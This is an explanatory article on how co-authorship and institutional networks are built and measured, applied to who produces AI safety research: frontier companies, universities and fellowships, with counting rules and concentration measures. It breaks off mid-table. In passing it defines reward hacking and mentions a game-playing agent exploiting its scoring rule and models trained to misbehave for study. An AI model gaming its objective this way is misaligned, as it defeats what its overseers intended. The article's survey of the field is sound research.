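# Co-authorship and institutional networks in AI safety research

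## How co-authorship networks are built and measured

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. The field's boundaries are loose. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces its technical side to a 2016 agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well on an objective in an unintended way), oversight when there is too much for humans to check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Later work includes alignment (giving a system the intended aims), control (limiting the damage if it has other aims) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Frontier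 companies, which train the most capable general models, do a good deal of this research; examples include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Universities and nonprofit institutes also do it, as do fellowship programmes such as MATS, which borrow mentors from other organisations.

Authorship matters in AI safety research because a company that studies the risks of its own products has the best access to those products but also a stake in the findings. If a few companies produced most of the research, their choices about what to study and publish would shape what everyone else knows about the risks, and governments would have few outside experts to consult. Even if many institutions produced the research, the field could still depend on a few people who connect its groups, and those groups would lose touch if one of these people changed employers or signed a confidentiality agreement.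 The main public evidence on both points is the record of who wrote papers together and where they worked at the time.

### From a list of papers to a network

Mathematicians have long counted, for fun, how many shared papers separate them from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian who published at least 1,400 of them. In 2001 the physicist Mark Newman turned this pastime into a method. For *The structure of scientific collaboration networks* and the longer *Who is the best connected scientist?*, he took lists of papers from four databases in physics, biomedicine and computer science and built a co-authorship network from each. A co-authorship network is a graph whose points are authors and whose lines, or ties, join people who wrote a paper together. To build one, a program reads the papers, adds a point for every new name, and draws a tie between each pair of authors on a paper. The hard part is deciding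 when two names belong to one person. Newman's biomedical network had more than a million people.

Newman used only papers from 1995 to 1999, partly so that the network would be roughly static. A network built from a decade of papers can't be assumed to be roughly static, because a path through it may combine a tie from the first year with one from the last.

In a simple example, six authors write three papers. A, B and C, who all work at a company, write paper 1. C writes paper 2 with D, who works at a university. D writes paper 3 with E and F, who work at the same university.

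Paper 1 produces the ties A–B, A–C and B–C, paper 2 produces C–D, and paper 3 produces D–E, D–F and E–F. Together they form two triangles joined by a single line. A path links every pair of authors, so the giant component, the largest set of authors linked in this way, is the whole network. Without paper 2, it would split into two halves. In most of Newman's networks, the giant component held 80 to 90 per cent of the authors. In computer science it held 57 per cent, and he suspected this was because the database covered only about 160 participating institutions. A large giant component is therefore normal in a science, and a small one may only mean that papers are missing from the data.

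An institutional network is built from the same list, with organisations as the points. Only paper 2 produces a tie, between the company and the university. Papers 1 and 3 produce none, although an analyst may use them to set the size of the points. Most papers in real data are like papers 1 and 3. For *Constructing bibliometric networks* (2016), Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck collected 1.28 million papers from 2014 with authors at 750 large universities, and almost 70 per cent of those papers involved just one of the universities. Position in the network measures outside collaboration and is a poor measure of output, because an institution that publishes a lot on its own can sit at the edge or drop out altogether.

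Analysts also have to decide how to measure the strength of an institutional tie. The simplest method is to count shared papers. *What holds AI safety together?*, a mapping of 200 AI safety papers by social science PhD students, instead adds ln(1 + a × b) for each shared paper, where a and b are the numbers of authors from the two institutions. A ten-author paper then adds 3.26 to the tie if each institution has five authors, and 2.30 if one has nine and the other has one. The reasoning is that more pairs of people in contact make a stronger link, which is sensible, though the data don't determine the exact curve.

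### Credit and concentration

Even before a network is built, joint papers make it ambiguous how many papers each institution wrote. Under full counting, every institution on a paper gets credit for one whole paper. The company in the example gets 2 credits (papers 1 and 2) and the university gets 2 (papers 2 and 3), for a total of four credits for three papers. Fractional counting divides the credit for each paper among its institutions in proportion to their shares of its authors. The company and the university then each get half a credit for paper 2, and 1.5 credits in total.

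The two methods agree about the ranking here only because the example is symmetrical. Suppose a fourth paper has one author from the company and nine from the university. Full counting then gives each institution 3, while fractional counting gives the company 1.6 and the university 2.4. Full counting measures how often an institution takes part, so it favours institutions that join many projects in a small role. Fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work an institution did, on the rough assumption that all authors of a paper contributed equally.

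Concentration is the share of the total that the largest few institutions hold. It is usually measured by the top-k share, which is the sum for the k largest institutions divided by the total. The share depends on the denominator, so it is important to check which one was used. In the three-paper example, the company appears on 67 per cent of the papers but holds 50 per cent of the full-counting credits.

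A top-k share also hides how the leaders divide their part. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge markets, includes everyone:

H = Σ s_i²

where s_i is the share of institution i. The index runs from 1/N, when N institutions have equal shares, up to 1, when one has everything. Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized institutions that would produce the same concentration. Imagine a field in which three institutions hold 20 per cent each and forty others hold 1 per cent each, and another in which the leaders hold 50, 5 and 5 per cent and the same forty trail behind. The top-3 share is 60 per cent in both. The Herfindahl index is 0.124 in one and 0.259 in the other, equivalent to about eight equal institutions against about four. Fractional credits suit the index best, because they add up to the number of papers.

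### Finding the people in the middle

Output does not identify the people who connect a field. For that, analysts mostly use betweenness centrality, which counts how often an author lies on the shortest paths between other authors:

betweenness of v = Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st

The sum runs over all pairs of other authors s and t. σ_st is the number of shortest paths between them, and σ_st(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v. If a pair has two shortest paths and v is on one of them, that pair adds 1/2 to v's score.

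In the example, C connects A and B to D, E and F, so it lies between six pairs and scores six. D also scores six because it connects E and F to A, B and C. A, B, E and F score zero. Some software divides each score by the number of possible pairs, which is ten here, so C and D get 0.6. Newman counts the two ends of a path as part of it, which adds five to every author's score in this network but doesn't change the ranking.

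He also found a fast way to calculate the sum, which shows what the measure counts. The method starts from A and sorts everyone by distance: B and C are one step away, D is two, and E and F are three. Everyone begins with a score of 1. Then, from the far end inwards, each person adds their score to that of the next person on the way to A. E and F bring D's score to 3, and D brings C's to 4. Subtracting C's own 1 leaves 3, the number of people A can reach only through C. The method repeats this from every author, adds up the results, and halves them because each pair has been counted twice.

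Eigenvector centrality rewards something else, namely ties to people who themselves have good ties. Each author's score is proportional to the sum of their co-authors' scores:

λ x_i = Σ w_ij x_j

Here x_i is the score of author i, w_ij is the strength of the tie between i and j (1 for every tie, in the simplest version), and λ is the largest number for which the equations have a solution. A computer can find the scores by giving everyone the same score, replacing each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores, rescaling, and repeating until the numbers settle. In the example, C and D score 1.41 times as high as the other four. Betweenness and eigenvector centrality can rank authors differently in larger networks. An author whose only two ties lead to two otherwise separate groups can have very high betweenness and a modest eigenvector score, and a member of one big, dense team can have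 the reverse.

Top-k shares can be computed for paths as well as for papers. In the example, nine pairs consist of one company author and one university author. Eight of those pairs are connected through C or D, and the ninth is C and D themselves. Roytburg and Miller use such a share, the fraction of shortest paths between two research communities that run through the most connected authors.

High values are hard to interpret without a comparison, because shortest paths concentrate on a few co-authors in ordinary science too. Newman calculated how the shortest paths to each physicist in the Los Alamos preprint archive divide among that physicist's co-authors. On average, 64 per cent came through one co-author and another 17 per cent through the next. About 70 per cent of the paths to Newman himself, from some 44,000 scientists, ran through two people. A finding that a few authors connect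 the AI safety network would be surprising only if they did so more than this ordinary concentration implies.

### What a hundred authors do to a network

A paper with n authors produces n(n − 1)/2 ties, so ten authors make 45 ties and a thousand make 499,500. Newman doubted that all the pairs on a thousand-author paper had become acquainted. High-energy physicists in his data had an average of 173 co-authors over five years, and he asked whether such a network could represent their community at all.

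Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues measured how much papers with long author lists distort a network of universities. Of their 1.28 million papers, 702 (0.05 per cent) had physics-style author lists spanning more than 20 universities. Removing those papers removed 62 per cent of the ties. When every tie counted at full strength, almost all the universities fell into one large cluster and national borders seemed to matter little. The universities separated largely by country once the 702 papers were removed or the ties were weighted.

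Newman's remedy is to weaken each tie in proportion to the length of the list. A paper with n authors adds 1/(n − 1) to the tie between any two of them, and the weights add up over all the papers that the two share:

w_ij = Σ 1/(n_k − 1)

where n_k is the number of authors on shared paper k. Two people who have written together on papers with four, two and three authors get 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6. In the six-author example C–D has weight 1 and the other six ties have weight 0.5. The reasoning is that an author divides a fixed amount of attention among the co-authors. A convenient result is that each author's weights sum to the number of joint papers he or she has written: 2 for C, 1 for A. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues arrive at the same formula and call it fractional counting for networks.

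Newman's weighting only partly corrects for large teams. On a hundred-author paper, every tie shrinks to 1/99 and the paper's total weight falls from 4,950 to 50, but a two-author paper has a total weight of only 1. The formula equalises what a paper gives to each author, so a paper with more authors still counts for more. The ties also remain in place. If an analyst counts paths in steps, the hundred people are still one step apart, and weighting does not change betweenness. To include the weights in the paths, Newman set the length of a tie to the inverse of its weight, so that two members of the hundred-author team are 99 units apart unless they have also written something in a smaller group. This had a large effect on his rankings. The physicists with the shortest average distance to everyone else, measured in steps, were always experimentalists from big teams. When he used weighted distance,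 the fifth best connected of some eight thousand high-energy theorists was a man with three co-authors, all very well connected and closely tied to him.

Eigenvector centrality is especially sensitive to papers with many authors. In an unweighted network, a single hundred-author paper can give its own authors the highest scores, since each of them has 99 neighbours who also have 99 neighbours. If each link is weighted by 1/(n − 1), where n is the paper's number of authors, a hundred-author paper whose authors have no other co-authors affects the scores no more than a two-author paper in the same position.

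Studies weight co-authorship ties differently. In *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network*, Šamárek and Martinek (2026) use the open database OpenAlex and weight a tie by the number of shared papers, ignoring the length of the author list. *What holds AI safety together?* uses 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on a paper, and incorrectly calls this Newman's weighting. Newman's formula is 1/(n − 1), without the square root. A hundred-author paper gives each of its authors a total weight of about 10 with the square root and 1 with Newman's formula. The square root therefore corrects much less for long author lists, and AI papers from large companies can have very long ones.

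### Do groups keep to themselves?

Whether companies and universities work together is a question about ties between groups. The simplest measure is homophily:

homophily = ties within a group / all ties

In the example, six of the seven ties are within the company or within the university, so homophily is 6/7, or 0.86. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the group sizes. In a field where university authors hold 90 per cent of all tie ends, pairing the ends at random would produce a homophily of 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²).

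Assortativity removes that baseline. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, starts from a table of fractions. The entry e_ij is the fraction of ties that run from group i to group j, with each cross-group tie split evenly between e_ij and e_ji, and a_i is the fraction of all tie ends that belong to group i. Then

r = (Σ e_ii − Σ a_i²) / (1 − Σ a_i²)

The first term in the numerator is homophily, and Σ a_i² is the homophily that random pairing of tie ends would produce. So r is 0 when the groups mix at random and 1 when no tie crosses between them. In the example, each group has half of the tie ends, so Σ a_i² is 0.5 and r = (0.857 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.71. For comparison, Newman found an r of 0.586 for the schedule of American college football, where teams play mostly within their own conference.

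| Six-author example | Every tie counts 1 | Ties weighted 1/(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of C–D | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of each other tie | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eigenvector score of C and D (others = 1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Homophily | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Assortativity | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Weighting lowers both mixing measures here because the only cross-sector tie comes from the paper with the fewest authors. If cross-sector papers tended to have more authors than other papers, weighting would raise them.

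The lowest possible score depends on the number of groups. With two equal groups, a network in which every tie linked authors from different groups would score −1. With four equal groups, such as companies, universities, nonprofits and governments, the lowest possible score is −0.33, because even random mixing pairs authors from different groups most of the time. A score of −0.2 would then indicate a marked preference for co-authors from other groups.

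Newman also estimates the error in r by recalculating r with each tie left out in turn, adding up the squared changes and taking the square root. In the example the error is 0.32, nearly half the size of r, as expected with only seven ties. The method treats every tie as an independent measurement, but ties from the same paper are not independent, since one decision by one company can create thousands of them. The real uncertainty in a set of papers with long author lists must therefore be larger than the formula gives.

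### Null models

A null model is a randomised version of a network that shows which results would appear without the effect a study claims. The idea dates back to at least 1938, when Jacob Moreno and a colleague, Jennings, compared the dining-partner choices of 26 girls at a New York training school with seven networks they had randomised by hand.

The easiest version keeps every tie in place, reassigns the group labels at random, recalculates homophily, and repeats this many times. The six-author network is small enough to try all 20 ways of assigning three company labels and three university labels. Average homophily across them is 0.40, and only two reach 0.86, the real arrangement and the one with the two labels swapped. The probability of getting so high a value by chance is therefore 2 in 20, or 0.10. With only six people, even a network that looks perfectly divided cannot pass the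 customary 0.05 threshold.

Shuffling labels tests whether the groups matter, given the network, but not whether the network's own shape is unusual. To test that, analysts rewire the ties while preserving each author's number of them. Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016), in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, describe the standard move, the double edge swap. The program picks two ties at random, u–v and x–y, and replaces them with u–x and v–y. In the example, swapping A–B and E–F for A–E and B–F leaves all six authors with as many co-authors as before and lowers homophily from 6/7 to 4/7. If a swap would tie someone to themselves, or duplicate an existing tie in a network that allows only one per pair, the program leaves the network as it is and counts it again as a sample. After enough swaps, the network is close to a random draw from all those with the same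 numbers of ties, and the analyst can compare the real network with thousands of such draws. If the real network differs from them, the difference cannot be merely a consequence of some authors having many co-authors.

Chodrow (2019), in *Configuration Models of Random Hypergraphs*, points out that rewiring single ties assumes that every paper has exactly two authors. The rewired network treats Paper 1 in the example, which is one event with three participants, as three separate events. Chodrow tested the consequences on a network of geology papers, using clustering, a measure of how often two of an author's co-authors are also co-authors of each other. The real value was 0.820. Rewiring ties gave an average of 0.00035, which makes the real clustering look extraordinarily high. When he instead moved authors between papers, keeping each author's number of papers and each paper's number of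 authors, the average was also about 0.820, so nearly all the clustering came from papers having several authors.

One of Roytburg and Miller's two tests rewires author-to-author ties, so this objection applies to it. Rewiring breaks up the tight clusters that form among co-authors of the same paper and creates shortcuts across the network. A real network will therefore tend to look more divided than a rewired one, and more dependent on a few connectors, even if researchers in different groups have no aversion to working together. The label shuffle does not have this problem.

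When two people share several papers and the analyst keeps each as a separate tie, the analyst also has to decide whether two networks count as different if they differ only in which of one author's papers is paired with which of the other's. Fosdick and colleagues argue that, for most such data, the two should count as the same network. This choice can decide the result. In Chodrow's data on congressional bills, the real clustering of 0.608 is far above the random average of 0.451 under the rule that Fosdick and colleagues favour, but slightly below the average of 0.611 under the other rule.

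### What a shared byline proves

Newman called co-authorship a fairly strict test of acquaintance, but he didn't consider strictness a problem as long as the test was the same for everyone. Most people who have written a paper together know each other quite well. He discussed errors in both directions. Some co-authors barely know each other, such as members of very large collaborations, laboratory directors who sign every paper from their laboratory, and biomedical researchers who were listed for supplying a reagent. People can also know each other's work intimately and never write a paper together. Newman traced the shortest paths between Duncan Watts and László Barabási, two network researchers who knew each other personally but had no paper in common. One link between them was a paper on spin glasses, a topic in the physics of magnets.

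A missing co-authorship tie is weak evidence that researchers are separated, and a long path between them is weak evidence that ideas travel slowly. Roytburg and Miller make the same point about their data, which measure active collaboration and leave out influence through reading and citation. A byline also doesn't show who funded the work, supplied the computing power, or had the right to stop publication, all of which bear on whether a company controls a line of research.

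Institutional ties are weaker evidence still, because they rest on the affiliation an author chose to list. *What holds AI safety together?* may credit universities with work done elsewhere, since its authors acknowledged in reply to a reader that people on nonprofit fellowships may list their graduate programme. In the six-author example, C and D are both named on paper 2, C with a company affiliation and D with a university one. The two organisations may have planned a project together, but it is just as possible that D supervised C's doctorate and C joined the company a month before the paper came out.

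## Counting papers by institution

The simplest evidence on who produces AI safety research is a count of papers per institution, which needs only a list of papers and a rule for giving credit. Three recent lists are intended to cover the field. Depending on the list and the rule, first place goes to Carnegie Mellon University, the MATS fellowship, Google DeepMind, or the University of Louisville and Oxford jointly.

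### The broadest count

The largest list by far is in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research Almanac*, a website of research statistics that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains. It draws on a merged database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, too many to sort by hand, so the observatory trained a classifier to find the ones about AI safety. The observatory's definition of AI safety is very broad, covering robustness, misspecification (giving a system the wrong objective), unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment.

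According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant or not. Colleagues independently marked 256 of them using the same definition, and the two sets of labels agreed 75 per cent of the time. The team then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them matches on words, venues or dates. They used the rules to give provisional labels to these articles and 15,000 others, and trained the classifier on those labels. In testing, 73 per cent of the articles it tagged were about AI safety, and it found 80 per cent of the AI safety articles. The 73 per cent is probably optimistic because staff had picked many of the test articles for looking relevant. Only about 3 per cent of AI articles in the full database carry the safety tag, and false positives make up a larger share of tagged articles when relevant ones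 are rare.

For 2019 to 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory credits Carnegie Mellon with 646 AI safety articles, Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The next seven are MIT (452), Stanford (445), Berkeley (412), Google (363), Georgia Tech (358), the Technical University of Munich (340) and Microsoft (326). These are full counts, so an article written jointly by several institutions counts once for each.

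The row with 363 articles is Google's, although text copies of the tables omit the name and give only the country, the United States. The observatory's company tables for autonomy and for AI in medicine also have a row without a name. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions Google among the leading companies in both subjects, and every other company it mentions has a row of its own. The autonomy table also has a separate row for DeepMind, so Google's 363 articles probably exclude DeepMind's. DeepMind is not among the ten leading companies in AI safety, so it has at most 76 articles, and adding them could lift Google from seventh place to sixth at most.

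We can estimate the total number of articles, which we need to measure concentration, from the country figures. The 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation make up 21 per cent of the total. Because that percentage is rounded, the total must lie between about 55,000 and 57,700. The same calculation for the nine other countries in the table lowers the upper limit to 57,500, so 56,000 is a close estimate. The ten leading institutions have 4,424 credits between them, or 7.9 per cent of 56,000, and Carnegie Mellon alone has a little over 1 per cent. The ten institutions' share of the listed articles must be somewhat lower than 7.9 per cent, because an article by Carnegie Mellon and Google together counts as two credits.

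Eight per cent is a small share for ten institutions, but it is close to the figure for AI research in general. The country figures in the Emerging Technology Observatory's equivalent tables for the whole field imply about 1.84 million articles, and the ten leading institutions hold at most 7 per cent of them. Seven of the ten largest producers of AI safety research are American, whereas nine of the ten largest producers of AI research in general are Chinese and the other is France's national research centre. The ten largest corporate publishers appear on up to 3.2 per cent of AI safety articles, about twice their share of AI articles in general (1.5 per cent), where no company comes near the top ten.

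Concentration is higher among the most-cited tenth of articles from each year. In this group, the ten leading institutions, with Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon and Google at the top, account for up to 17.5 per cent of AI safety articles, compared with 15 per cent for AI in general.

### The companies that are missing

The ten companies with the most AI safety papers are Google (363), Microsoft (326), IBM (241), Amazon (194), Tencent (162), Alibaba (125), Meta (124), Robert Bosch (93), Nvidia (83) and Baidu (76). Anthropic and OpenAI are absent, although both do a great deal of safety research. Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, is presumably on the list because a definition of AI safety that includes robustness also covers driving software.

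The Emerging Technology Observatory also publishes profiles of single companies. Its *OpenAI* lists 20 AI safety articles by that company between 2015 and 2025, and its *Anthropic*, which uses an older edition of the data, lists 4 up to 2024. Those numbers look much too small. A hand search of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 found 80 papers on making AI development safe. The observatory warns that its publication data lag most for companies that are new or have only recently begun to publish more. Much of what frontier companies write also never reaches a journal. The company table is therefore decent evidence about large, old technology firms but nearly worthless for Anthropic.

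### What missing affiliations do to the 8 per cent

An article with no recorded affiliation counts towards the total of 56,000 but is not credited to any institution. Missing affiliations therefore lower every institution's apparent share, which counteracts the double counting that makes the sum too large. If a quarter of the articles had no recorded affiliation, the leading ten institutions would hold up to 10.5 per cent of the rest. If half had none, they would hold up to 16 per cent. Applying those percentages to the whole field also assumes that the incomplete records resemble the complete ones. They may not if, for instance, company preprints lose their affiliations more often than university journal articles do.

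It is hard to tell how many affiliations are missing, but the country table gives some indication. Its ten countries add up to 31,800 articles, or 57 per cent of the total, even with internationally co-authored articles counted more than once. At least 43 per cent of the articles therefore have no recorded author in any of the ten. Some of those come from other countries, such as Brazil or the Netherlands, but the ten leading countries add up to 70 per cent for AI research in general and 73 per cent for the most cited AI safety articles. The share for all safety articles is probably lower because little-cited ones often lack affiliations. If so, part of the higher concentration among well-cited articles comes from better records.

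Earlier editions of the Almanac support the same conclusion. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, 40 per cent of them with American authors. The observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, with an American share of 30 per cent. The total is now 56,000 and the American share 21 per cent. The number of American articles thus rose from roughly 12,000 to 13,500, then fell to 11,829. That fall makes no sense as a trend, because moving the window forward by a year replaced 2018 with 2024, and by the observatory's own figures American output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024.

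According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the observatory rebuilt its system for matching authors to organisations and stopped using Web of Science, a large commercial index, which removed about 7 per cent of its publications. The new system added three million affiliations across the database, but corrections also lowered some counts. Google was one of the three largest producers in the 2018–2023 edition and is now seventh, but because the data changed, this drop doesn't show that Google has cut back on safety research.

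None of these problems comes close to reversing the main result. Ten institutions with a sixth of the output would not be an oligopoly even if half the affiliations were missing. But the result depends on the observatory's definition of AI safety, under which a paper on gender bias in word embeddings counts as much as one on deceptive behaviour in frontier models.

### Leading a paper and appearing on one

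A much narrower count, from 2026, starts from the 55,794 papers accepted by the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, between 2019 and 2026, not including NeurIPS 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning risks from frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Only the first class counts as safety here, which excludes much of what the Almanac includes. It contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent of the total. Interpretability is the largest topic among them with 657 papers, ahead of alignment training with 457.

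The project then looked for the institutions behind these papers in the full texts, which were available for about 2,300. A program searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed tie to at least one name on the list. The other three-quarters had no detected link to organised AI safety, and their share has grown slightly over the years.

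For the papers with a tie, the project counted institutions in two ways. It chose one lead organisation for each paper, and it also counted every organisation with an affiliated author:

| Organisation | Papers led | Papers with any affiliated author |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | – |
| Mila | 46 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | – | 74 |
| Anthropic | – | 51 |

(The table has only the three leaders by the first method and the three leading companies by the second. Mila is an AI research institute in Montreal.)

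Google DeepMind has authors on 107 papers and leads 42. Companies have lower counts in the first column because a company is counted as leading a paper only if its own people lead it. A paper with one DeepMind researcher among university authors therefore doesn't count as led by DeepMind. The rule for fellowship programmes is looser, since a programme counts as the host of a paper even when its name appears only in the acknowledgments.

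Suppose two doctoral students from different universities write a paper during a MATS fellowship, with a DeepMind researcher as mentor and third author. They list their universities on the first page and thank MATS at the end. The lead rule assigns this paper to MATS, and the count of any affiliation also credits DeepMind. The Almanac's method would give one credit to each university and one to DeepMind, but none to MATS, because it uses affiliations and not acknowledgments. Fractional counting would give the two universities and DeepMind a third each. All of these methods are defensible, but they measure slightly different things. The lead rule comes closest to showing where people did the work. The count of any affiliation seems more useful for judging how much the field depends on frontier companies, since a mentor's employer may have a say over which papers the mentor can put their name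 on.

Mila's second place needs correcting, but the published numbers don't make that possible. The project was deliberately lenient in assigning lead organisations outside industry, and it acknowledges crediting Mila with some papers that Mila's members had only co-authored or mentored. It did not extend this leniency to DeepMind and Anthropic, whose counts would rise considerably if it had. The four-paper gap between Mila and DeepMind is therefore meaningless, and DeepMind might well lead both columns under one consistent rule.

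These counts rank only the organisations the project looked for. A university department that is not on the list could publish fifty papers and not appear. The counts are also a little low for every institution, because the search misses mentors thanked deep in an appendix. The project estimates that it missed about 10 per cent of affiliations.

How far three companies dominate AI safety research depends almost entirely on which papers are counted. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have 232 credits between them, so they account for at most 10 per cent of the 2,300 papers and at most 39 per cent of the 600 with a tie to the organised field. Even the 10 per cent may surprise readers who know the Almanac's company table, where none of the three appears.

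### Who pays

Authors also name their funders in the acknowledgments. They credit Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, in 120 papers, far more than any other funder. The next philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller charitable fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, with 8. No institution has a lead comparable to Open Philanthropy's in any of the author counts.

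The twelve-to-one ratio should be read with caution because it compares numbers of papers, not dollars. The count misses corporate money, since a company that pays its own researchers has no reason to thank itself. It can also miss indirect support. If a foundation pays for a fellowship and the fellow thanks only the fellowship, the count for a large funder will be too low. Still, Open Philanthropy did not support most of the field's papers, although it dominates the field's philanthropic funding. Its 120 papers are only a fifth of the 600 with a tie and about a twentieth of all the conference safety papers.

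### One researcher and one university

The third list comes from *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025), which searched Scopus, a commercial index of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. It found 608 between 1995 and June 2025. The University of Louisville and the University of Oxford lead with 25 papers each, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 17 and Berkeley with 16. Google and DeepMind are listed separately, with 7 each. Together they would have up to 14, just behind Berkeley.

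Louisville's place at the top is surprising because it has no large AI safety group. It is very likely due to one person, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist there who has written about the dangers of uncontrollable AI for well over a decade. In Azmi and colleagues' table of authors, he has 25 papers, the same number as his university. His engineering school is also listed as a separate institution, with 16 papers. Further down, Utrecht University and TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, have 11 papers each. Their counts also seem to come mostly from individual authors: Nadisha-Marie Aliman of Utrecht has 11 papers, and Leon Kester of TNO, who often wrote with her, has 10.

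Without the duplicate engineering school, and with the next institution moved up, the top ten account for at most 24 per cent of the papers, three times the share in the Almanac. Much of this apparent concentration comes from the small size of the list. Twenty-five papers are 4 per cent of 608 but less than 0.05 per cent of 56,000. With a list this short, one can't tell an institution with a large research programme from one with a single enthusiastic researcher.

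### Where the differences come from

| | Almanac | Conference papers | Azmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2019–2024 | 2019–2026 | 1995–June 2025 |
| AI safety papers | about 56,000 | 2,328 | 608 |
| Selection | classifier, broad definition | language model, narrow definition | two phrases |
| What earns a credit | any recorded affiliation | leading the paper, or any affiliation, for listed organisations only | any recorded affiliation |
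| Share of the three leaders | 3% | 6% (papers led) | 11% |

The effect of the counting rule is the easiest to isolate because the conference project applied two rules to the same papers. MATS ranks first under one rule. DeepMind ranks first under the other, with more than twice as many papers as it leads. The rule alone explains this change, since the venue, definition and years were the same.

The effects of venue and breadth of definition are harder to separate, but the sizes of the lists allow a rough estimate. Over the six years that both cover, the Almanac has about 56,000 safety articles and the conferences have 585, a ratio of 96 to 1. The Almanac has 1.84 million AI articles of every kind, and the conferences accepted 31,566 papers in total, a ratio of 58 to 1. Most of the difference therefore comes from venue. The remaining factor of 1.6 arises because safety makes up 3 per cent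 of AI articles in the Almanac and just under 2 per cent of papers at the conferences. The true effect of the broader definition could be larger if the conferences publish more than their share of work on fairness and explainability.

The two counts also cover different periods. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, so three-quarters of the safety papers in the conference count date from 2025 and 2026, after the Almanac's figures end. This partly explains why Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, is prominent in the conference count but absent from the Almanac's list.

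The phrase search has a different bias, towards people who call their work AI safety. If the Almanac were scaled down to 608 papers, Carnegie Mellon would have 7 and Oxford, which is not in the Almanac's top ten, would have fewer than 4. In the Scopus list they have 17 and 25. British authors appear on 19 per cent of the Scopus papers and 4 per cent of the Almanac's. Oxford was an early centre of philosophical work on the subject, and people there used the label when most engineers working on robustness did not. The published table's cutoff of 7 papers is enough to explain the absence of Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which would have about 6 and 5 when scaled down in the same way.

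The Almanac is fairly strong evidence that no institution, and no group of ten, produces a large part of the research that falls under a broad definition of AI safety. The conference papers are better evidence about work on frontier models, and three companies appear on at most a tenth of them. That share could understate the companies' role in topics where access to their own models matters most. The conference project found only 9 papers on control and 5 on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them). Research of this kind often comes out as preprints, company reports and blog posts, which a count of accepted conference papers leaves out.

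## Comparing companies with universities

Frontier companies produce a small part of AI safety research by number of papers but look dominant by number of citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities and concluded that a handful of technology companies dominate research on AI safety and reliability. In its data, the universities write most of the papers but the companies receive most of the citations, so the conclusion depends on whether citations are a good measure of concentration.

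### How the comparison works

The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with the rest of Google included under Google DeepMind. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that had an author at one of these eleven institutions and a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. Because OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and few from OpenAI, they added research from those two companies' websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

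To find the safety papers, they kept every paper with at least one of 23 words or phrases, such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", in its title or abstract. A language model then rejected about two-thirds of these. They name three different OpenAI models for this step in different places. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The universities had 795, or 12 per cent of their papers, and the companies had 383, or 15 per cent of theirs. The definition is broad enough to include privacy, fairness and ordinary performance testing, so it is closer to the Almanac's definition than to the conference count's.

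The search was stricter for universities than for Anthropic and OpenAI. A university paper had to mention language models or something similar, but everything the two companies published as research counted as generative AI, including blog posts, unless it was a system card, a product promotion or a duplicate. The search would probably exclude a Berkeley paper about a game-playing agent that exploits its scoring rule but would include an OpenAI post on the same subject. Meta was at a disadvantage because Strauss and colleagues did not search its website.

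Fractional counting applies to citations as well as papers, so if one of ten authors works at MIT and the paper has 1,000 citations, MIT gets 100. The shares of authors who work elsewhere are not credited, which is the main reason 9,439 papers produce only about 5,100 credits.

Strauss and colleagues give each author only one affiliation. For an author who lists several, they choose one of their eleven institutions if they can, and otherwise the first on the list. A professor who lists the University of Toronto and Google therefore counts entirely as Google. The rule prevents double counting, but it favours the eleven institutions over all others.

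### Papers and citations

For generative AI as a whole, the universities have more than twice as many papers as the companies and about two-thirds as many citations:

| Institution | Citations | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 19,701 | 828 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 17,030 | 878 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 13,010 | 433 | 30 |
| MIT | 12,276 | 607 | 20 |
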